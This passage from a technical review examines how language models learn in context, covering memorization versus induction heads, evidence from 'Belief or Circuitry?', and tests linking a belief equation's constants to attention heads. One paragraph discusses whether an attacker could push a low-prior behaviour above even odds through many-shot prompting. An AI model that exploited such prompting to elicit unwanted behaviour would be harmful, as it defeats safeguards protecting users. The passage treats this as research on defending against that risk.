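ΔL is how much memorizing lowers the loss on the training tasks. C_M and C_G are the complexities of the two strategies, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data needed to carry out each one. They fitted the constants α, β and γ. The network's prediction is a mixture of the two strategies' predictions, with weight σ(η) on memorizing.

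Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours generalizing, which needs no list of tasks. Memorizing has the lower loss, so the model switches to it if training lasts long enough. More training tasks make the list longer and delay the switch.

Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the equation's three constants from part of the data in 11 training runs, then predicted the networks' outputs at other stages of training and with other numbers of tasks. The average R² for linear regression was 0.97 over many variations of the setup. The equation also correctly predicted that the time until the switch grows faster than the number of tasks, although the last two switches they measured came later than predicted.

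The N^(1−α) term in the belief equation comes from here, but correctly predicting how weights change over many training steps is not evidence about how a fixed model responds to more examples.

Gibson and colleagues show that loss and complexity don't fully explain which strategy a network learns. Their networks went straight to memorizing when there were fewer than about 94 training chains, and formed an induction head when there were more. Slowing only the learning of the induction head roughly doubled this threshold. That didn't change either strategy's loss or complexity, so a trade-off between loss and complexity can't explain the shift unless each strategy also has its own learning speed. Chance also mattered near the threshold, where some of 64 networks with different random seeds formed an induction head early and others never did in 50,000 steps.

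The two studies agree better about large numbers of tasks. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above about 7,000 chains the network never switches to memorizing, however long it trains, mainly because the last MLP can't decode that many tables. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider MLPs have a smaller complexity penalty and memorize more. Both results suggest that MLP capacity limits memorization.

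Gao and Gao's repeat gate has a similar explanation on a smaller scale, since it formed only when the training data made it useful. Such explanations could eventually account for reader heads in language models. But they would be hard to test on web text, where nobody can list the tasks, and they wouldn't by themselves give the learning curve of a finished model.

### Belief and copying in the same model

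*Belief or Circuitry?* looked for both mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B. Its prompts are random walks on a graph whose 16 nodes are unrelated words, so each word is followed by one of its neighbours. Within a prompt, the walk alternates between a grid and a ring. An induction head could predict the next word by copying whatever followed the current word earlier, while a model that infers structure would represent the whole graph.

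The paper concludes that both happen in parallel. This is plausible, but each piece of evidence has another possible explanation.

The fitted prior was lower for the grid, which has 24 connections, than for the ring, which has 16. The paper interprets this as a penalty on complexity, which copying heads wouldn't produce. But comparing only two graphs can't separate the effect of complexity from that of other differences. Each word on the ring has only two neighbours, so the same transitions recur more often, and copying might also work sooner there.

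When the two walks were equally common and used the same words, both layouts appeared in the average activations, in separate directions. The paper argues that copying would have produced a single blend of the two. The result shows that the activations contain information about both graphs, but it doesn't show which heads put it there or whether the model uses it.

Patching provides causal evidence. Copying the late activations at the final word from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, or the reverse, transferred almost all of the preference for one graph over the other. It also raised the probability of neighbours that had never followed that word in the receiving prompt. But the donor prompt was 1,400 tokens long and ended on the same word, so those transitions had probably appeared in it many times. The patch may have carried over an answer that an induction head had already copied.

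Steering is harder to explain by copying, because the steering vector is an average over many other prompts. Adding the average difference between grid and ring prompts recovered 45% of the preference for the grid, while random and shuffled vectors did almost nothing. However, the steering vector was much less effective at promoting the particular connections that the prompt hadn't shown. This suggests that the model has a general signal for each type of graph and gets many of the details by copying.

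*Belief or Circuitry?* also cites a 2026 essay in which Arditi identifies induction heads in this model and argues that they fully explain its behaviour on the task. Ablating those heads would test this claim. If the general signal survives and still affects the answer, the model has a second mechanism. The paper lists such ablations as future work.

### Matching the belief equation to parts of a large model

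Large language models have no known posterior to compare against, so the practical goal is to use circuit measurements to set the constants of a behavioural law. The terms of the belief equation have plausible counterparts in the circuits, but every match below is a hypothesis.

| Term in the belief equation | Possible counterpart | What should be true if they match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | P, the part of the margin that follows word meaning | It stays the same at every shot count |
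| Evidence | R, the part that follows the examples | It grows with the number of shots and depends on the reader heads |
| Sum over examples | The weighted combination of function vectors | Each example's effect on the log-odds follows the evidence law |
| Diminishing returns, α | The fixed attention budget of the reader heads | Evidence levels off in long prompts |

The first two matches can be tested together. Bigelow and colleagues claim that steering changes the prior, so if P is the prior, steering a model towards the ordinary meanings of the labels should raise P without changing R. Ablating reader heads should lower R without changing P. Bigelow and colleagues already have a suitable steering vector for their rotated sentiment task, so a researcher would only need to add prompts with the normal labels. If steering also changes R, either steering changes more than the prior or R and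 P aren't the right way to divide the margin. Post-training raised both R and P by similar factors in Qwen, which suggests that they share some later stage of processing.

For function vectors, a researcher could test how much one example matters in prompts of different lengths by replacing its contribution with an uninformative vector and measuring the drop in log-odds with 5 examples and with 20. If evidence simply adds up, the drop should be the same in both. If evidence grows as the square root of N, the drop should be about half as large with 20 examples. If later layers respond in a fixed way to a plain average, the drop should be a quarter as large, because each example has a quarter of the weight in the average that it has with 5.

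This test would also show whether something after the attention heads restores the count, as normalization does in Mohammadpour and Franke's networks. If something does, the drop in log-odds would shrink more slowly than the example's share of the vector.

### Does the evidence level off?

The match between α and the attention budget is the most interesting one, because the two sides make different predictions for long prompts. In a prompt with two equally common labels, a reader head helps the correct answer in proportion to its attention on matching labels minus its attention on the others. If the head's scores stay fixed, the read law gives this difference as

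$$\frac{N\,(e^{L}-1)}{N\,(e^{L}+1)+2B}$$

where B is the weight of everything in the prompt except the labels. For the head in the earlier worked example, with e^L = 4 and B = 10, the difference is 0.30 at 4 shots, 0.45 at 12 and 0.55 at 48, and it can never exceed 0.60. This is already a curve with diminishing returns. Real readers may level off even sooner, because Gao and Gao found that their total attention to matching labels hardly changed as prompts grew from twelve examples to eighteen.

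Such a curve has the form E·N/(N + h), where E is the most evidence that the examples can ever supply and h is the number of shots at which half of it has arrived. Over a limited range it can pass for a power law, as with Wessel's Llama head. With E = 6 and h = 8, it equals √N at both 4 and 16 shots and stays within about 0.2 nats of it in between. A researcher who fitted the belief equation to that range would get α close to 0.5, although nothing in the model follows a power law. The two forms separate in longer prompts. With a prior of −4, they predict:

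| Shots | Evidence grows as √N | Evidence levels off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 8 | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 50% | 50% |
| 32 | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| 64 | 98.2% | 79.1% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 83.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 88.1% |

The difference is greater for behaviours with a lower prior. At a prior of −7, the crossover comes at 49 shots under the square-root law. If the evidence levels off at 6 nats, there is no crossover, and an attacker could not make the behaviour more likely than not with any number of examples. A developer who wrongly assumed this limit would underestimate the danger of long prompts, so the assumption needs a direct test before anyone relies on it.

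Swapped word labels are a better place to look for levelling off than the persona curves, since some models learn swapped labels only partly, even in very long prompts. For the persona curves, Bigelow and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected the model to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples, which makes a low plateau unlikely.

A plateau below 100% wouldn't be decisive, because Arora and colleagues' law also has one. Their ceiling, P⁺, is the probability of the answer when the model is certain of the task. Steering could distinguish this ceiling from evidence that has levelled off. Suppose the probability has stopped rising at 88%, and a steering vector adds 2 nats to the prior log-odds. If 88% is the ceiling, the probability stays there. If the evidence has levelled off, the log-odds rise from 2 to 4 and the probability rises to 98%.

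Even if the log-odds levelled off, that wouldn't prove that attention is responsible. The researcher would also need to record the readers' attention at each shot count. If attention and evidence level off together, and h calculated from the heads matches h fitted to the curve, then a constant in the behavioural law can be derived from the circuit. If attention stays flat while the evidence keeps growing, some later part of the model must respond more strongly in longer prompts. The researcher could test for that directly by patching the same reader outputs into prompts with 12 and 48 examples and comparing how far the margin moves in each.
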